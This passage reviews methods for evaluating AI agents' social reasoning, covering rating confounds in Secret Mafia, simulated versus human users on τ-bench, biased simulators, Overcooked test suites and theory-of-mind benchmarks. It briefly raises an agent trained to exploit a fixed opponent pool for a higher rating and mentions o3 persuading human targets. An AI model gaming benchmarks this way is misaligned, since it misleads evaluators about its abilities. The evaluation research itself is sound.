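Opponents' mistakes distorted the Secret Mafia ratings further. The top small agent made an illegal move in only 4 of its 130 games, but an opponent made one in 129 of them. The system corrected many of these mistakes and play continued, but 61 of the games ended because of an opponent's illegal move. Games that ended early lasted fewer than three turns on average, instead of the usual 8 to 12. The agent may have earned its high rating mostly by following the rules while others broke them. The organisers call this an "error-survival confound" and describe the Secret Mafia rankings as preliminary.

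To make later results comparable, the organisers released a fixed set of opponents called MG-Ref. It contains agents from four teams for Secret Mafia and from three teams for the other games. All of them come from the division for small models and have good ratings and relatively few mistakes. A new agent plays 198 games against them, with a balanced schedule of seats and roles. The balance matters in Secret Mafia because the two secret partners win more often than the other players. The opponents' ratings stay fixed, and the results list each side's mistakes separately.

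This holds the pool of opponents constant but doesn't remove the pairing effect. A developer could train an agent to exploit these few opponents, and its rating would rise even if it got no better at reading other opponents.

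## Can a simulated partner stand in for a person?

A fixed set of AI opponents makes results comparable, but it doesn't show how an agent would do with people. Many testers therefore use a simulated user, a language model instructed to play a human user. Simulated users make very large tests practical. In *Disclosure-Gated User Simulation for Companion-Agent Evaluation*, Liu, He and colleagues (2026) ran 8,400 conversations to compare 12 chatbots under seven versions of one test. With human users, the same number of ten-minute conversations would have taken 1,400 hours.

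Simulated users also make a test repeatable. A tester can start the same conversation again with a different agent, or change one line of the user's instructions and keep everything else the same. Because the tester wrote those instructions, they know the user's goals and secrets in advance, which is never quite true with a person.

None of this helps if simulated users behave so differently from people that the scores mislead. Several studies from 2026 checked.

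### Customer service with 451 people

τ-bench tests customer-service agents. A simulated customer contacts an airline or a shop, for example to change a booking or return an item. The agent looks up records, follows company policy and makes changes. It succeeds if the database ends up in the right state. In *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks*, Zhou, Sun and colleagues (2026) replaced the simulated customer with 451 people, who role-played the same instructions across 165 tasks, with three conversations per task. The agent was always GPT-5.2. The researchers then had 31 language models play the customer in the same tasks.

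In one task, a person played a customer who wanted to return an air purifier. When the agent asked for a name, a postcode and an order number, the person typed only a name and postcode. The lookup failed, so the person tried again with a user ID, and later answered "I am not sure" when asked which order it was. GPT-4o, playing the same customer, gave its details in full sentences and said it didn't remember the order number. Once the agent had found the order, GPT-4o confirmed the item, the order number and the refund method in a single message. The return took eight turns with the person and three with GPT-4o.

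About 29% of people's messages had three words or fewer, compared with 1% of GPT-4o's. People used a polite expression in 15% of messages and GPT-4o in 49%. When something went wrong, people sometimes got annoyed, while simulated customers tended to suggest an alternative.

The agent succeeded in 63.6% of the conversations with people. It did better with most of the general-purpose models, reaching 77.8% with the easiest. With nearly 500 human conversations, the 63.6% has a margin of error of about four points, so the largest gaps are too large to be due to chance. The agent did worse with four models trained specifically to imitate users or human behaviour than it did with people, which Zhou, Sun and colleagues attribute to those models' trouble following complex role-playing instructions.

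The people also disagreed with the automatic scoring, judging the agent successful in 70.6% of the conversations that the database check had marked as failures. The same check was used for people and simulated users, so the comparison is still fair, but "success" here means passing that check rather than satisfying the customer.

### How the User-Sim Index works

Zhou, Sun and colleagues combine their comparisons in a User-Sim Index, which runs from 0 to 100:

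$$\text{USI} = \tfrac{1}{6}\big(D_1 + D_2 + D_3 + D_4 + 100\,(1-\text{ECE}) + \text{Eval}\big)$$

The four $D$ terms cover communication style, how users share information, how they ask for and express clarity, and how they react to errors. Each is an average over several simple measures, such as the share of polite messages. If a measure has the value $M$ for the simulated users and $H$ for people, its score is

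$$100 \times \frac{2\min(M, H)}{M + H}$$

For politeness, GPT-4o's 49.0% and people's 15.3% give a score of 48. For short messages, 1.0% and 29.0% give a score of only 7.

Expected calibration error (ECE) measures how much the agent's success rate with simulated users differs from its success rate with people. The researchers sort the tasks into five bands of difficulty, calculate the absolute difference between the two rates in each band, and average these differences, weighting each band by its number of tasks. Eval measures how closely the model's ratings of conversations match people's ratings.

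| Who played the customer | User-Sim Index | ECE, in percentage points |
|---|---|---|
| People, compared with other people | 92.7 | 8.1 |
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | 76.0 | 11.9 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 74.7 | 11.1 |
| GPT-5.1 | 73.5 | 17.2 |
| GPT-3.5-turbo | 62.1 | 33.9 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 61.7 | 10.1 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 60.3 | 8.1 |
| Claude Opus 4 | 59.2 | 13.9 |

Stronger models don't reliably make better simulated users. The index rose with each main GPT model, from 62.1 for GPT-3.5-turbo to 73.5 for GPT-5.1. But Gemini 2.0 Flash scored 13 points higher than the much newer Gemini 3.1 Pro, and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, at 66.0, scored higher than Claude Opus 4. All of these models are older than the best models of late 2026, which may score differently.

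A tester who mainly wants to know how often an agent would succeed with people shouldn't choose a simulator by this index. Claude 3.7 Sonnet had the fourth-lowest index of the 31 models, yet its ECE was as low as that between different groups of people. It lost most of its points for style and behaviour, which make up four of the six terms. One of the measures is how often the user types a dash. Zhou, Sun and colleagues recommend looking at the index's parts separately.

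They also tried to fix the problem with a prompt that told GPT-5-mini to reveal information gradually, vary its tone, express uncertainty and get frustrated after errors. On 50 tasks, it became less polite and gave away less at the start, but it also became twice as uncertain as people. Its index fell from 70.9 to 64.6, and its ECE rose from 18 to 29 points.

### Too easy or too hard, depending on the task and the speaker

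*Lost in Simulation* (Seshadri, Cahyawijaya and colleagues, 2026) found that an agent's success rate depends on which model simulates the user, so testers cannot correct for inflated scores by subtracting a fixed amount. With GPT-4o as the agent on the retail half of τ-bench, changing only the model that played the customer moved the success rate from 67.0% (Claude Sonnet 3.7) to 75.9% (Claude Sonnet 4.5).

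One study ran each task five times with GPT-4o as both agent and customer, then chose three tasks for each number of successes from zero to five to test with people. Participants in the United States, India, Kenya and Nigeria each attempted four of these 18 tasks as the customer. With American participants, the agent succeeded in 31% of attempts at the tasks it had always failed in simulation, but in only 39% of attempts at the tasks with a 60% success rate in simulation.

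Part of the error on the hardest tasks may come from how the researchers selected them. An agent that solves a task 20% of the time will fail it five times in a row about a third of the time. So the agent was probably unlucky on some of the "0%" tasks, and its success rate would have risen in any new set of conversations, even with the same simulator. Selection can't explain the result on the moderate tasks. The agent solved about 68% of all retail tasks in simulation, so its 60% success rate on the moderate ones should, if anything, have risen in new conversations. However, each group contained only three tasks.

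The size of the error also depended on who was speaking. The ECE was 11.7 points for white Americans who mostly spoke Standard American English and 20.3 for Black Americans who mostly spoke African American Vernacular English. The agent succeeded 50.6% of the time with the first group and 39.4% with the second, a difference that remained significant after adjustment for age, education, experience with AI and task difficulty. Among participants under 35, the ECE was 18.9 for Indians and 13.0 for speakers of Standard American English. Even a perfect simulator would show some error, because ECE ignores the sign of each difference and chance differences therefore can't cancel out.

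Adjusting the simulated user reduced the ECE for some groups and raised it for others. Limiting polite phrases reduced it for speakers of African American Vernacular English and for Indian and Kenyan participants, but raised it for speakers of Standard American English and for Nigerian participants. Giving the simulated user a local name and city reduced the ECE by 7.9 points for Indian participants but raised it by 8.6 points for Kenyan participants.

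### Simulated users that favour one agent

People talked to only one agent in each of these studies, GPT-5.2 in one and GPT-4o in the other. The results therefore show that replacing people with a simulator changes an agent's score, but not whether it changes which of two agents scores higher.

In *On Evaluating User Simulators for Interactive Agents* (November 2026), Zhou, Hsu and colleagues studied rankings using records of real people working with agents on websites, games, designs and other projects. A simulated user took over the real user's request and worked through it with a new agent. The researchers then planted ten faults in the simulated users, one at a time, and checked whether existing methods for judging simulators gave the faulty ones lower scores. One fault made the simulated user excuse a chosen agent's errors, accept its imperfect work and give it warmer feedback.

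All four earlier sets of measures missed this favouritism, although it changed the agents' scores and ranks. Three of the four caught five or six of the ten faults, and the behavioural part of the User-Sim Index caught none. Some combined scores were higher for simulated users told to approve broken work. A simulated user can sound natural and stick to the original request while giving feedback that has little to do with what the agent did.

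The researchers' own set of measures caught all ten faults. It caught favouritism by comparing the simulated users' ranking of agents with a reference ranking. The signal was weak unless the bias was widespread. When a tenth of the chosen agent's conversations involved a biased user, an unbiased set of conversations outscored a biased one 55% of the time, where chance would give 50%. When all of them did, the figure was 99%. The method also needs a trustworthy reference ranking, which here came from about 1,000 real sessions per agent. A tester who has such a ranking can use it to check a simulator before trying new agents.

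The researchers planted the favouritism, so detecting it doesn't show how often simulated users favour an agent when nobody tells them to. They also compared agent rankings from six ordinary simulators with the ranking from real users. The closest ranking still reversed six of the 36 possible pairs of the nine agents, giving a Kendall's $\tau$ of 0.67 (the share of pairs in the right order minus the share in the wrong order). A simulator based on Claude Sonnet 5 had the best overall score of the six, but it reversed ten pairs.

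### From customer service to theory of mind

In a test of theory of mind, the agent is supposed to work out what its partner knows or wants, so a partner who states this early leaves the agent nothing to infer. Early disclosure matters less in a customer-service test. An agent handling the return of an air purifier can't infer the order number from the customer's behaviour and has to ask for it or look it up, so a customer who volunteers the number only saves the agent a step.

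Suppose that a partner cares most about one of four issues, and the agent has to identify it. The partner reveals it unprompted with probability $d$. Otherwise, the agent infers it correctly with probability $p$, so its score is

$$S = d + (1-d)\,p$$

With a partner who reveals nothing, an agent that infers the partner's mental state perfectly scores 100% and an agent that guesses scores 25%. If the partner reveals the answer early in 80% of games, the first agent still scores 100% but the guesser scores 85%. The gap shrinks from 75 points to 15, and a tester would need roughly 17 times as many games to detect it with the same confidence.

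Ideally, a simulated partner would reveal about as much as people do, and for similar reasons. One who never volunteers anything would also be unrealistic, since people sometimes volunteer information, as o3's human targets did in the MindGames persuasion experiments. The service studies found that simulated customers give away facts such as names and order details too early. They didn't measure whether simulated users reveal beliefs or preferences just as quickly, although models that tend to give complete answers may well do so.

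The finding that simulated users are too cooperative should also carry over, because a partner who quietly works around a misunderstanding hides the agent's mistake. Zhou, Hsu and colleagues describe a person who reported that a game overlay was "just like not updating". A simulated user in the same project told the agent which function calls to fix, so the agent didn't have to work out what the user meant.

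Differences in politeness matter much more in a counselling test, where tone is evidence of what someone feels, than in rock-paper-scissors. The percentages measured in one test don't apply to other tests. For example, τ-bench agents did up to 14 points better with simulated customers, but that figure can't be used to estimate how much a negotiation score is inflated. The gap between speakers of different dialects might be larger in a test that depends on inferring what people think or feel, but none of these studies tested that.

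Liu and colleagues address early disclosure in conversations with AI companions. Their simulated user has a list of things it might say, ranging from surface facts to feelings to deep vulnerabilities, and five successive gates control how deep it may go. The companion opens the third gate by accurately reflecting the user's feelings once, without judgement or pushy advice. To reach the deepest material, it must keep doing this and then respond well when the user reveals something personal. If the companion lectures or judges, the user drops back a gate and becomes guarded. A companion therefore can't get a high score just by asking a lot of questions.

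The researchers then trained another version of the simulated user without information about which gate guarded which item. The ranking of the 12 companions changed more than it did when they reran the original test, but no companion's score changed detectably. Replacing the trained simulator with a prompted GPT-5.1 barely changed the ranking but raised every score. A tester who checked only the ranking would miss the increase and might wrongly conclude that the companions had passed some fixed standard.

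The version that Liu and colleagues released has a correlation of 0.993 with the benchmark's published leaderboard. But a simulated user produced that leaderboard too, so the correlation doesn't show that people would rank the companions the same way. The gates also open in the same order for every user, so an agent could learn to reflect feelings first and hold back advice with everyone, without having to tell one user from another.

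### When one model writes both sides

In the extreme form of early disclosure, the characters don't need to tell each other anything. Many early simulations of social life used a single language model to write the whole conversation. The model had access to both characters' goals and secrets, so each character could act on things that only the other was supposed to know.

Zhou, Su and colleagues (2024), in *Is this the real life?*, measured the effect with GPT-3.5 and Mixtral 8x7B, using scenes from Sotopia. They compared three arrangements:

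- One model wrote the whole conversation.
- Two separate agents each saw only their own character's goals and secrets.
- Two separate agents each saw both characters' goals and secrets.

In one scene, Naomi has been driving for five hours and wants her friend Lena to take over, but Lena wants to rest. When one model wrote both parts, Naomi yawned, and Lena asked whether she was tired and then suggested that they stop somewhere. This suits both of them, although Lena never said that she didn't want to drive. The model had access to both characters' goals, so it could write this solution without Naomi learning Lena's. When separate agents played the two friends, they tended to talk at length and repeat themselves.

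GPT-4 rated how well the characters achieved their goals. Across all the scenes, they did significantly better when one model wrote everything, or when two separate agents could see each other's secrets, than when each agent knew only its own. In a task where two people had to find a mutual friend, separate agents that shared secrets did about as well as the single model, so missing information had been the main obstacle. Sharing secrets did not close the gap when the characters haggled over a second-hand item. The single model always brought the two sides to a deal, while separate agents often walked away. A single model therefore controls what both characters decide as well as what they know.

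Such scripts also made poor training material. Zhou, Su and colleagues trained GPT-3.5 on 1,252 conversations in which one model wrote both sides, and it improved only a little when it had to play one character without seeing the other's goals. The scripts contain few examples of a character finding out what the other wants, because the model that wrote them was given both characters' goals.

Most current simulators keep the two sides of the conversation separate. The problem can return if a tester accidentally puts the user's private instructions in the agent's prompt, or uses a machine-written conversation to show how two people came to understand each other.

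### Do better scores on stories help in conversation?

Developers who want more socially skilled models can train them on the static tests. In *Does Theory of Mind Improvement Really Benefit Human-AI Interactions?* (May 2026), Gong, Chen and colleagues tried four methods of improving theory of mind in GPT-4o and Llama 3.1 8B. They prompted both models either to anticipate what the user will need ("foresee and reflect") or to work out first what the user knows and wants ("perspective-taking"). They gave only Llama further training on theory-of-mind stories, either by having it imitate correct answers or by reinforcement learning.

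They measured the effects on a static test (HiToM, with the stories rewritten in the first person) and on several kinds of simulated interaction. These are the changes from the unmodified model, with an asterisk for changes in the conversation scores that were statistically significant:

| Model and method | Static test, points out of 100 | Maths, physics and moral problems, points out of 100 | Counselling score | Emotional-support score |
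|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o, foresee and reflect | +1.7 | +0.25 | +0.21* | +0.18* |
| GPT-4o, perspective-taking | +2.3 | −0.55 | +0.21* | +0.06* |
| GPT-4o, imitation | +3.0 | +0.13 | +0.03 | +0.11* |
| Llama, foresee and reflect | +5.3 | −0.40 | +0.02 | +0.05 |
| Llama, perspective-taking | +4.0 | −1.53 | +0.12* | +0.08* |
| Llama, imitation | +4.6 | −1.76 | −0.01 | −0.06* |
| Llama, reinforcement learning | not reported | −0.57 | +0.01 | −0.06* |

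No method significantly improved the overall score on the problems, or the results in coding and document editing. In the emotional conversations, where scores started at about 7.4, the prompts usually helped a little. The size of a method's gain on static tests poorly predicted whether it would help. Reinforcement learning raised Llama's score on another static test, ToMi, from 61% to 81%, but made its emotional support slightly worse. Perspective-taking lowered both models' ToMi scores, but gave Llama its best results in both kinds of emotional conversation.

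Even the gains from the prompts may not come from theory of mind. The "foresee and reflect" prompt also included an instruction to keep a "helpful, engaging, and supportive tone", which could raise a counselling score by itself. A fairer comparison would give the unmodified model the same instruction.

Only one part of the study involved people. A hundred participants each chose an emotional topic, such as a break-up or trouble sleeping, and had three rounds of conversation. In each round, they ranked answers from every version of the model. Participants showed no significant preference among the versions of either model (p = 0.52 for GPT-4o and 0.94 for Llama). Gong and colleagues suggest that the improvements were too small for people to notice, and that people wanted different things. Some liked sympathy before advice, while others wanted a short list of things to do.

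The design made it hard for a version with better theory of mind to stand out, because participants compared single replies more than they compared partners. After each round, the conversation continued from the reply the participant had ranked first. By the third round, a version might have to continue a conversation that other versions had led. It had little chance to ask a question, learn something from the participant's answer and use it later.

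Gong and colleagues ran the problem-solving, coding and editing tasks only with simulated users. They reasoned that the simulations were already known to match real interactions, so a human study would merely confirm the results. The evidence from τ-bench is a reason to doubt this. The methods didn't help agents on these tasks, but if the simulated users explained everything clearly, the agents may have had little to gain from understanding people better.

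### The costs of human partners

People are also difficult partners because many don't do what the researcher asked. *Mind the Sim2Real Gap* reports that one author checked 51 of the human conversations and judged 11 inadequate, because the participant had role-played badly or filled in the survey carelessly. GPT-5 screened the rest. On the 51 checked by hand, it accepted two of the inadequate conversations and rejected six of the 40 good ones. If it tended to reject people who were terse or confused, the remaining participants would look more like simulated users, and the real gap between the two would be larger than the reported one.

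Gong and colleagues removed participants who finished in under five minutes or wrote irrelevant comments. Some screening is necessary, but impatient and careless people also use AI agents, so a study with strict screening measures how an agent does with unusually diligent users.

Human results are also noisy. With three conversations per task, an agent that solves a task 60% of the time will succeed in all three or fail in all three more than a quarter of the time. The average over 165 tasks can be reliable even though the results for single tasks aren't. A tester can't reduce the noise by repeating a task with the same person, because the person remembers the first conversation.

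Some user errors that look like noise may be part of what a test of theory of mind should measure. Seshadri and colleagues examined 45 failed conversations with people and 45 with simulated users, and blamed the user alone for 62% of the failures with people and 40% of those with simulated users. People misunderstood things or did only part of what the task required. But a perceptive agent can notice when a user has misread something and clear it up. If one agent's users make fewer mistakes than another's, the agent may deserve some of the credit, and a tester who discards every conversation with a user error would lose that evidence.

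Zhou, Sun and colleagues recommend using simulated users for broad comparisons of agents, then repeating a smaller set of easy and hard tasks with people to see whether the ranking holds. For theory of mind, the repeat needs at least two agents, since a single agent can't be ranked. It should also include tasks in which the partner knows or wants something that the agent has to discover. The tester can then count how often people reveal it unprompted, adjust the simulated user to match, and check the result with different people.

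## Can hand-written test suites separate social reasoning from other skills?

Testers who can't recruit enough people and don't trust a simulated user can script the partner themselves. They test one situation at a time instead of scoring a whole game, and agree beforehand on the right response. For example, if the partner is carrying soup to the serving counter and the agent is standing in the way, the agent should move, and the tester only has to check whether it did.

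Programmers use unit tests to check a program's output on inputs that are likely to cause trouble. In *Evaluating the Robustness of Collaborative Agents*, Knott, Carroll and colleagues (2021) applied this idea to agents that cooperate with people. They had first tried human partners, but people's behaviour varied so much that they would have needed a huge sample to learn anything. Average scores also hide rare failures. If one partner in a hundred walks away from the keyboard and the agent then stops working, its average reward falls by only about 1%, but in a product with many users the failure will happen every day.

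### Soup on the counter and a partner who has left

The tests take place in the cooking game Overcooked, which researchers adapted from a commercial video game in 2019. Two cooks share a kitchen laid out as a small grid, and both can see all of it. They put three onions in a pot, wait 20 time steps for the soup to cook, pour it into a dish and take it to the serving counter. The team earns points only by serving soup, 20 for each one.

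Knott and colleagues wrote ten types of test, in three categories:

- State tests (five types) put the agent in an unusual situation where the right response is the same whoever the partner is. In one, a finished soup is sitting on a counter, and the agent should pick it up and serve it.
- Agent tests (three types) have a right response that depends on the partner, but the agent can work it out from the current scene. In one, a stubborn partner insists on delivering the soup it is holding, and the agent has to get out of its way.
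- Memory tests (two types) require the agent to notice what the partner has been doing. In one, the partner stands still because the player has left the keyboard, and the agent should take over the partner's jobs.

The researchers varied the starting positions within each type, because small details can change what a trained agent does. They ran every test 50 times in each of four kitchens and reported the success rate.

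They used the suite on agents trained by reinforcement learning with two kinds of simulated partners. Imitators were neural networks trained to copy recorded human games. Planners were hand-written programs that list the jobs to be done, can take account of what the other cook seems to be doing, and choose a job. The researchers also measured each agent's average reward with 20 new partners, ten of each kind.

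None of the trained agents scored above 65% on the tests, and test scores often did not match average reward. Some agents started their training games from situations recorded in human games instead of from an empty kitchen. This raised their test scores, but their average reward stayed the same if they had trained with imitators and fell if they had trained with planners. Someone who looked only at reward would have dropped a method that made the agents more reliable in unusual situations.

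The opposite happened when agents trained with a mixture of imitators and planners instead of imitators alone. Their average reward rose, while their test scores stayed about the same. Knott and colleagues think the reward rose because the 20 new partners were the same kind of mixture, which would make the gain a partner confound. The whole gain came from one of the four kitchens, where a narrow corridor lets only one cook through at a time.

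### Passing a memory test without remembering

To check that the tests were reasonable, Knott and colleagues ran a planner on them at its most capable settings. It scored 86% on the state tests, 95% on the agent tests and 75% on the memory tests. They had expected it to do badly on the memory tests because it keeps no record of what its partner has done, but it scored higher on them than any of the trained agents, which did have memory.

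A footnote adds that the planner uses history only to detect when it has been stuck for some time, and then moves at random to free itself. Knott and colleagues did not expect this rule to help much on the memory tests, but they report no run without it. An agent waiting for an absent partner is stuck in this sense, so the rule may have mattered more than they thought.

Another, simpler explanation is that the cook never waits for anyone. Such a cook will serve the soup itself whether its partner has left or is about to reach for the same dish, so it passes the test with the absent partner without noticing the absence. Knott and colleagues take the planner's scores as a sign that the tests capture reasonable behaviour. That may be true, but the scores also mean that doing well on the memory tests is poor evidence that an agent has identified its partner.

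The planner's speed may also have affected its score. It scored 53% on the memory tests with settings fitted to human games, which included frequent pauses. Neither version of the planner remembers its partner, so if both scores cover the same kitchens, the 22-point difference must come from other skills, such as acting within the time limit.

Pairs of tests would fix much of this. The tester would show the agent two partners with different histories, then stop at a moment when the kitchen looks exactly the same in both games. In one game the partner has been serving soups promptly, so the agent should leave the soup and fetch an onion. In the other the partner hasn't moved for a minute, so the agent should serve the soup. Suppose that an agent without memory serves the soup with probability $p$. It must use the same $p$ in both games, so its chance of passing both is at most

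$$p\,(1-p) \le \tfrac{1}{4}$$

An agent with a fixed habit has $p = 0$ or $p = 1$ and never passes both. A score well above 25% on such pairs would show that the agent had used its partner's history, but it could have done so with a simple rule such as "take over from anyone who has stopped moving".

### Who decides what the right response is?

A suite like this depends heavily on its designers, who choose both the situations and the right responses. Knott and colleagues kept only situations in which they thought the right response would be obvious to a person with enough time to plan. They don't say whether anyone else checked these judgements or how people score on the tests. The imitators, which had learned from human games, passed only 21% of the state tests, 45% of the agent tests and 29% of the memory tests. These low scores probably reflect the imitators' weaknesses more than people's,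 but human scores would have settled the question.

Requiring an obvious response also excludes some of the cases where understanding the partner helps most. In one test, the partner is holding a dish, so the agent should fetch an onion. If the partner's hands were empty, the agent could reasonably fetch either a dish or an onion, depending on which job the partner prefers. Knott and colleagues discarded such cases, saying that they were fairly rare and that the remaining tests were hard enough for the agents of the time. For later agents, they suggest accepting any of several reasonable responses, but an agent could then pass without knowing what its partner prefers. It would be better to show the agent a few rounds in which the partner always fetches the dish, so that only one response is right.

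Nobody knows how much of the game ten types of test cover, either. An agent that passes 60% of the tests won't necessarily succeed in 60% of difficult moments with real people, because the designers decided how many tests of each type to include. Knott and colleagues don't claim it would. They say a suite is never final, since testers can keep adding failures as they find them, and that even a perfect score would not show that an agent is robust. In a short summary of the work, they argue only that a suite is a significant improvement on looking at reward alone, which covers unusual cases only if they happen to come up.

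Knott and colleagues found some of their situations by watching trained agents and playing against them. This is a good way to find those agents' weaknesses, but other agents may have different ones. An agent built on a language model might never be confused by a soup on a counter, but still fail to tell its teammate which cabinet to use. EnactToM's generated tasks can target the weaknesses of newer models, but this builds low scores into the test. Knott and colleagues expected their suite to be useful "for the foreseeable future" and proposed putting more human effort into harder measures once agents routinely did well on it. They also worried about fitting the method to the kitchens they had developed it in, so they designed the four kitchens in their main experiments afterwards.

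If every laboratory writes its own suite, nobody can compare the results. Rohin Shah, who co-wrote the suite by Knott and colleagues, similarly complained on the podcast TalkRL that people researching learning from human feedback would make up a new environment to test their own method instead of using a shared benchmark. Knott and colleagues did publish their tests for others to reuse and extend.

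### Unfamiliar partner or unfamiliar kitchen?

Starting training games from varied situations improved the agents' scores on the agent tests as well as the state tests. This suggests that some agents had failed with a stubborn partner because they had never seen the kitchen in that condition, not because they misjudged the partner. In *OvercookedV2*, Gessler, Ellis and colleagues (2025) investigated whether the same problem explained why agents trained in self-play did badly with unfamiliar partners.

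They illustrate it with a guessing game in which Alice sees a cat or a dog and presses any one of several buttons. Each button controls two numbered bulbs. The even-numbered one lights up for a cat and the odd-numbered one for a dog. Bob can always name the animal by checking whether the lit bulb's number is odd or even, so the players don't need to agree on a button. But agents trained in self-play failed with new partners, because each Bob had learned only about the bulbs that its own Alice used. A Bob trained with an Alice that pressed buttons at random succeeded with every partner. A bad cross-play score in this game therefore comes only from a lack of experience, whereas agents that have settled on different doors have incompatible conventions.

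In Overcooked, a stranger might leave a plate on a counter where the agent's usual partner never puts one. Gessler and colleagues tried some published agents and found that plates left on several counters could stop the agents from making progress, even in the simplest kitchen. Some agents stood in a corner, while others repeatedly picked up an onion and put it down again.

To measure how much this mattered, the researchers trained ten agents in the ordinary way and ten with added situations. For the second group, they proceeded as follows:

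1. They had every agent play with every other and saved every tenth moment of those games.
2. They trained each agent with a copy of itself as usual, but started each game from a randomly chosen saved moment.
3. They repeated both steps ten times, keeping the total amount of training the same as for the ordinary agents.

No agent learned from playing with another agent, so two agents could not develop a shared convention by training together. These are the average scores in the five original kitchens:

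| Kitchen | Ordinary training, with a copy | Ordinary training, with other agents | Added situations, with a copy | Added situations, with other agents |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cramped Room | 259 | 257 | 259 | 255 |
| Asymmetric Advantages | 278 | 278 | 277 | 276 |
| Coordination Ring | 214 | 96 | 269 | 198 |
| Forced Coordination | 199 | 138 | 200 | 193 |
| Counter Circuit | 163 | 59 | 184 | 140 |

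In the first two kitchens, even ordinary agents did as well with strangers as with copies of themselves, so these kitchens couldn't reveal any difficulty with strangers. In the other three, the total gap between self-play and cross-play fell from 283 points to 123. Part of the remaining gap exists because the agents also got better at playing with copies. In Coordination Ring, some found a faster routine worth about 300 points. Their average of 198 with other agents is only 16 points below what ordinary agents scored with copies.

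Gessler and colleagues conclude that the original game mostly tests whether agents can handle unfamiliar situations, and is therefore unsuitable as a benchmark for zero-shot coordination. The results support this, but the saved moments came from games among the same ten agents that later served as test partners, so each agent had seen the kinds of messy situations those partners create. Testing the agents with ten others from separate training runs would show how far the benefit extends.

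*Cross-environment Cooperation Enables Zero-shot Multi-agent Coordination* (Jha, Carvalho and colleagues, 2025) varied the kitchens and supports the same conclusion. Its agents trained only with copies of themselves, but in a huge variety of randomly generated kitchens. In the five original kitchens, which they had never seen, these agents did better with unfamiliar partners than agents that had trained in those kitchens, including some that had trained with many different partners. When 80 people played with the agents in two of the kitchens, the agents trained on varied kitchens scored higher than agents trained with varied partners, but lower than agents trained with the best specialised method. People rated them as better partners than that method's agents, and they bumped into people less often.

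A tester can use the same idea to diagnose a single failure. When an agent gets stuck with an unfamiliar partner, the tester restarts the game from that moment with a copy of the agent in the partner's place. If the two copies also get stuck, the situation alone can explain the failure. If they carry on normally, something about the partner's behaviour probably caused it.

### Hiding the recipe

Gessler and colleagues then built a new version of the game, OvercookedV2, in which cooks have something to learn from each other. The game has several ingredients, and a sign shows which recipe to cook. In their experiments, each cook can see only two squares away, and in the new kitchens only one cook can get close enough to see the sign. A correct dish earns 20 points and a wrong one loses 20. Without the penalty, the other cook could ignore its partner and serve the two possible recipes in turn.

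The game also randomises the recipe and starting positions. This matters because hiding information does little in a game without chance. If every game starts the same way and every move has a fixed effect, two cooks can succeed by repeating a memorised sequence of moves without looking at anything.

The six new kitchens come in three pairs. In the "grounded coordination" kitchens, pressing a button displays the recipe for a while but deducts points. The "test-time" kitchens have no such button, but the cooks find out whether each dish was right, so they can work out a code during the game. In the "demo cook" kitchens, the cook who has seen the sign can show its partner the recipe by putting the first ingredient in the pot.

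Gessler and colleagues tried four training methods: ordinary self-play, self-play with added situations, Other-Play, and Fictitious Co-Play, in which an agent trains with other agents at different stages of learning. The table shows average scores when agents played with others trained by the same method. The last column comes from the November 2026 study by Chirra and colleagues, in which language models wrote programs for this game and Hanabi.

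| Kitchen | Self-play | Added situations | Best of the four methods | Programs by Claude Fable 5.1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grounded coordination, simple | −55 | −17 | 46 | 134 |
| Grounded coordination, ring | −12 | −16 | 6 | 130 |
| Test-time, simple | −81 | −55 | 6 | 172 |
| Test-time, wide | −30 | −12 | 23 | 218 |
| Demo cook, simple | 36 | 112 | 112 | 196 |
| Demo cook, wide | 40 | 60 | 62 | 203 |

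Agents trained in self-play scored between 145 and 195 with copies of themselves, so most of the kitchens separate playing with a copy from playing with a stranger. The exception is the simple demo kitchen, where added situations reduced the gap between scores with copies and scores with strangers from 138 points to 54. That is about the same proportion as in the original game, so much of the difficulty in that kitchen still comes from unfamiliarity. In four of the other kitchens, the gap changed by at most 34 points. In the wide test-time kitchen, it fell from 220 to 142, but mostly because the agents got worse at playing with copies.

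In 2025, none of the methods solved these kitchens. In most of them, programs written by Claude Fable 5.1 now score nearly as well with one another as with copies of themselves, and the largest gap is 28 points. Chirra and colleagues checked whether the models had memorised the benchmark. The two Claude models named all six kitchens. GPT-6 Astra couldn't name any, yet its programs also beat all the earlier methods. No model could reproduce a kitchen's layout exactly, and the programs did well in two newly designed kitchens.

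The high scores don't show how the programs achieved them. Two programs written by the same model could get the same score by working out a code during the game or by both starting with the same one. Chirra and colleagues accept that shared knowledge from the models' training may help. But the agents are readable programs, so they could check the code, and they found programs that detect when a partner departs from a convention and then try to establish a new one.

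Researchers still publish results from the original kitchens, for example in *Shaping Zero-Shot Coordination via State Blocking* (2026). Readers of claims about cooperation in Overcooked should check which version of the game the researchers used.

### Building tests from recorded failures

Designers can also let real failures decide what to test. Ishfaq and Melo (2026), in *ToMAS*, a pilot study from September 2026, started from a public collection of 1,642 records of language-model agents working in teams, mostly on programming and similar tasks. Earlier researchers had labelled what went wrong in each one. Ishfaq and Melo took records labelled as misalignment between agents and turned one into a test item only if it met four conditions:

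1. A teammate has a role, belief, intention or piece of knowledge that a reader can identify.
2. Another agent acts without properly taking this into account.
3. The record contains enough evidence to say what the agent should have done.
4. The researchers can write a reasonably clear question and answer about it.

Of the 242 records they examined in full, 39 (16%) passed, 21 were ambiguous, 146 couldn't be converted, and 36 had no teammate with anything to understand. They had already set aside 258 records from one system, after a sample of eight suggested that its failures were about operating a tool. Most failures that looked like poor teamwork therefore couldn't become theory-of-mind items under these rules, which is a reason not to treat every coordination failure as a social one.

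Written rules make the selection easier to check than in Knott and colleagues' suite. Ishfaq and Melo, working separately, agreed on 17 of 18 sample records. Eight of the 18 were the easy cases from the excluded system, and the two agreed on nine of the other ten. Their agreement is about which records qualify, not whether the model answers are right.

Some items also depend heavily on knowledge unrelated to social reasoning. In one, an agent called the Coder writes a time in hours and minutes where a scheduling program requires a whole number from 0 to 23. The reference answer is that the Coder believes this format is valid, and that an agent called the Tester should check the format before testing the schedule. A model that doesn't know the program's rules will fail however well it understands its teammates. Evaluators could check whether a model knows the rules by asking about the format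 without mentioning any agents.

The items reflect the weaknesses of the agents that produced them. One software-development system supplied 36 of the 39, and 28 of those came from teams running the older model GPT-4o. None of the 86 records from the weaker model CodeLlama qualified, often because its agents had repeated themselves or got stuck in loops. A team's failure has to be fairly coherent for anyone to tell what one agent misunderstood about another.

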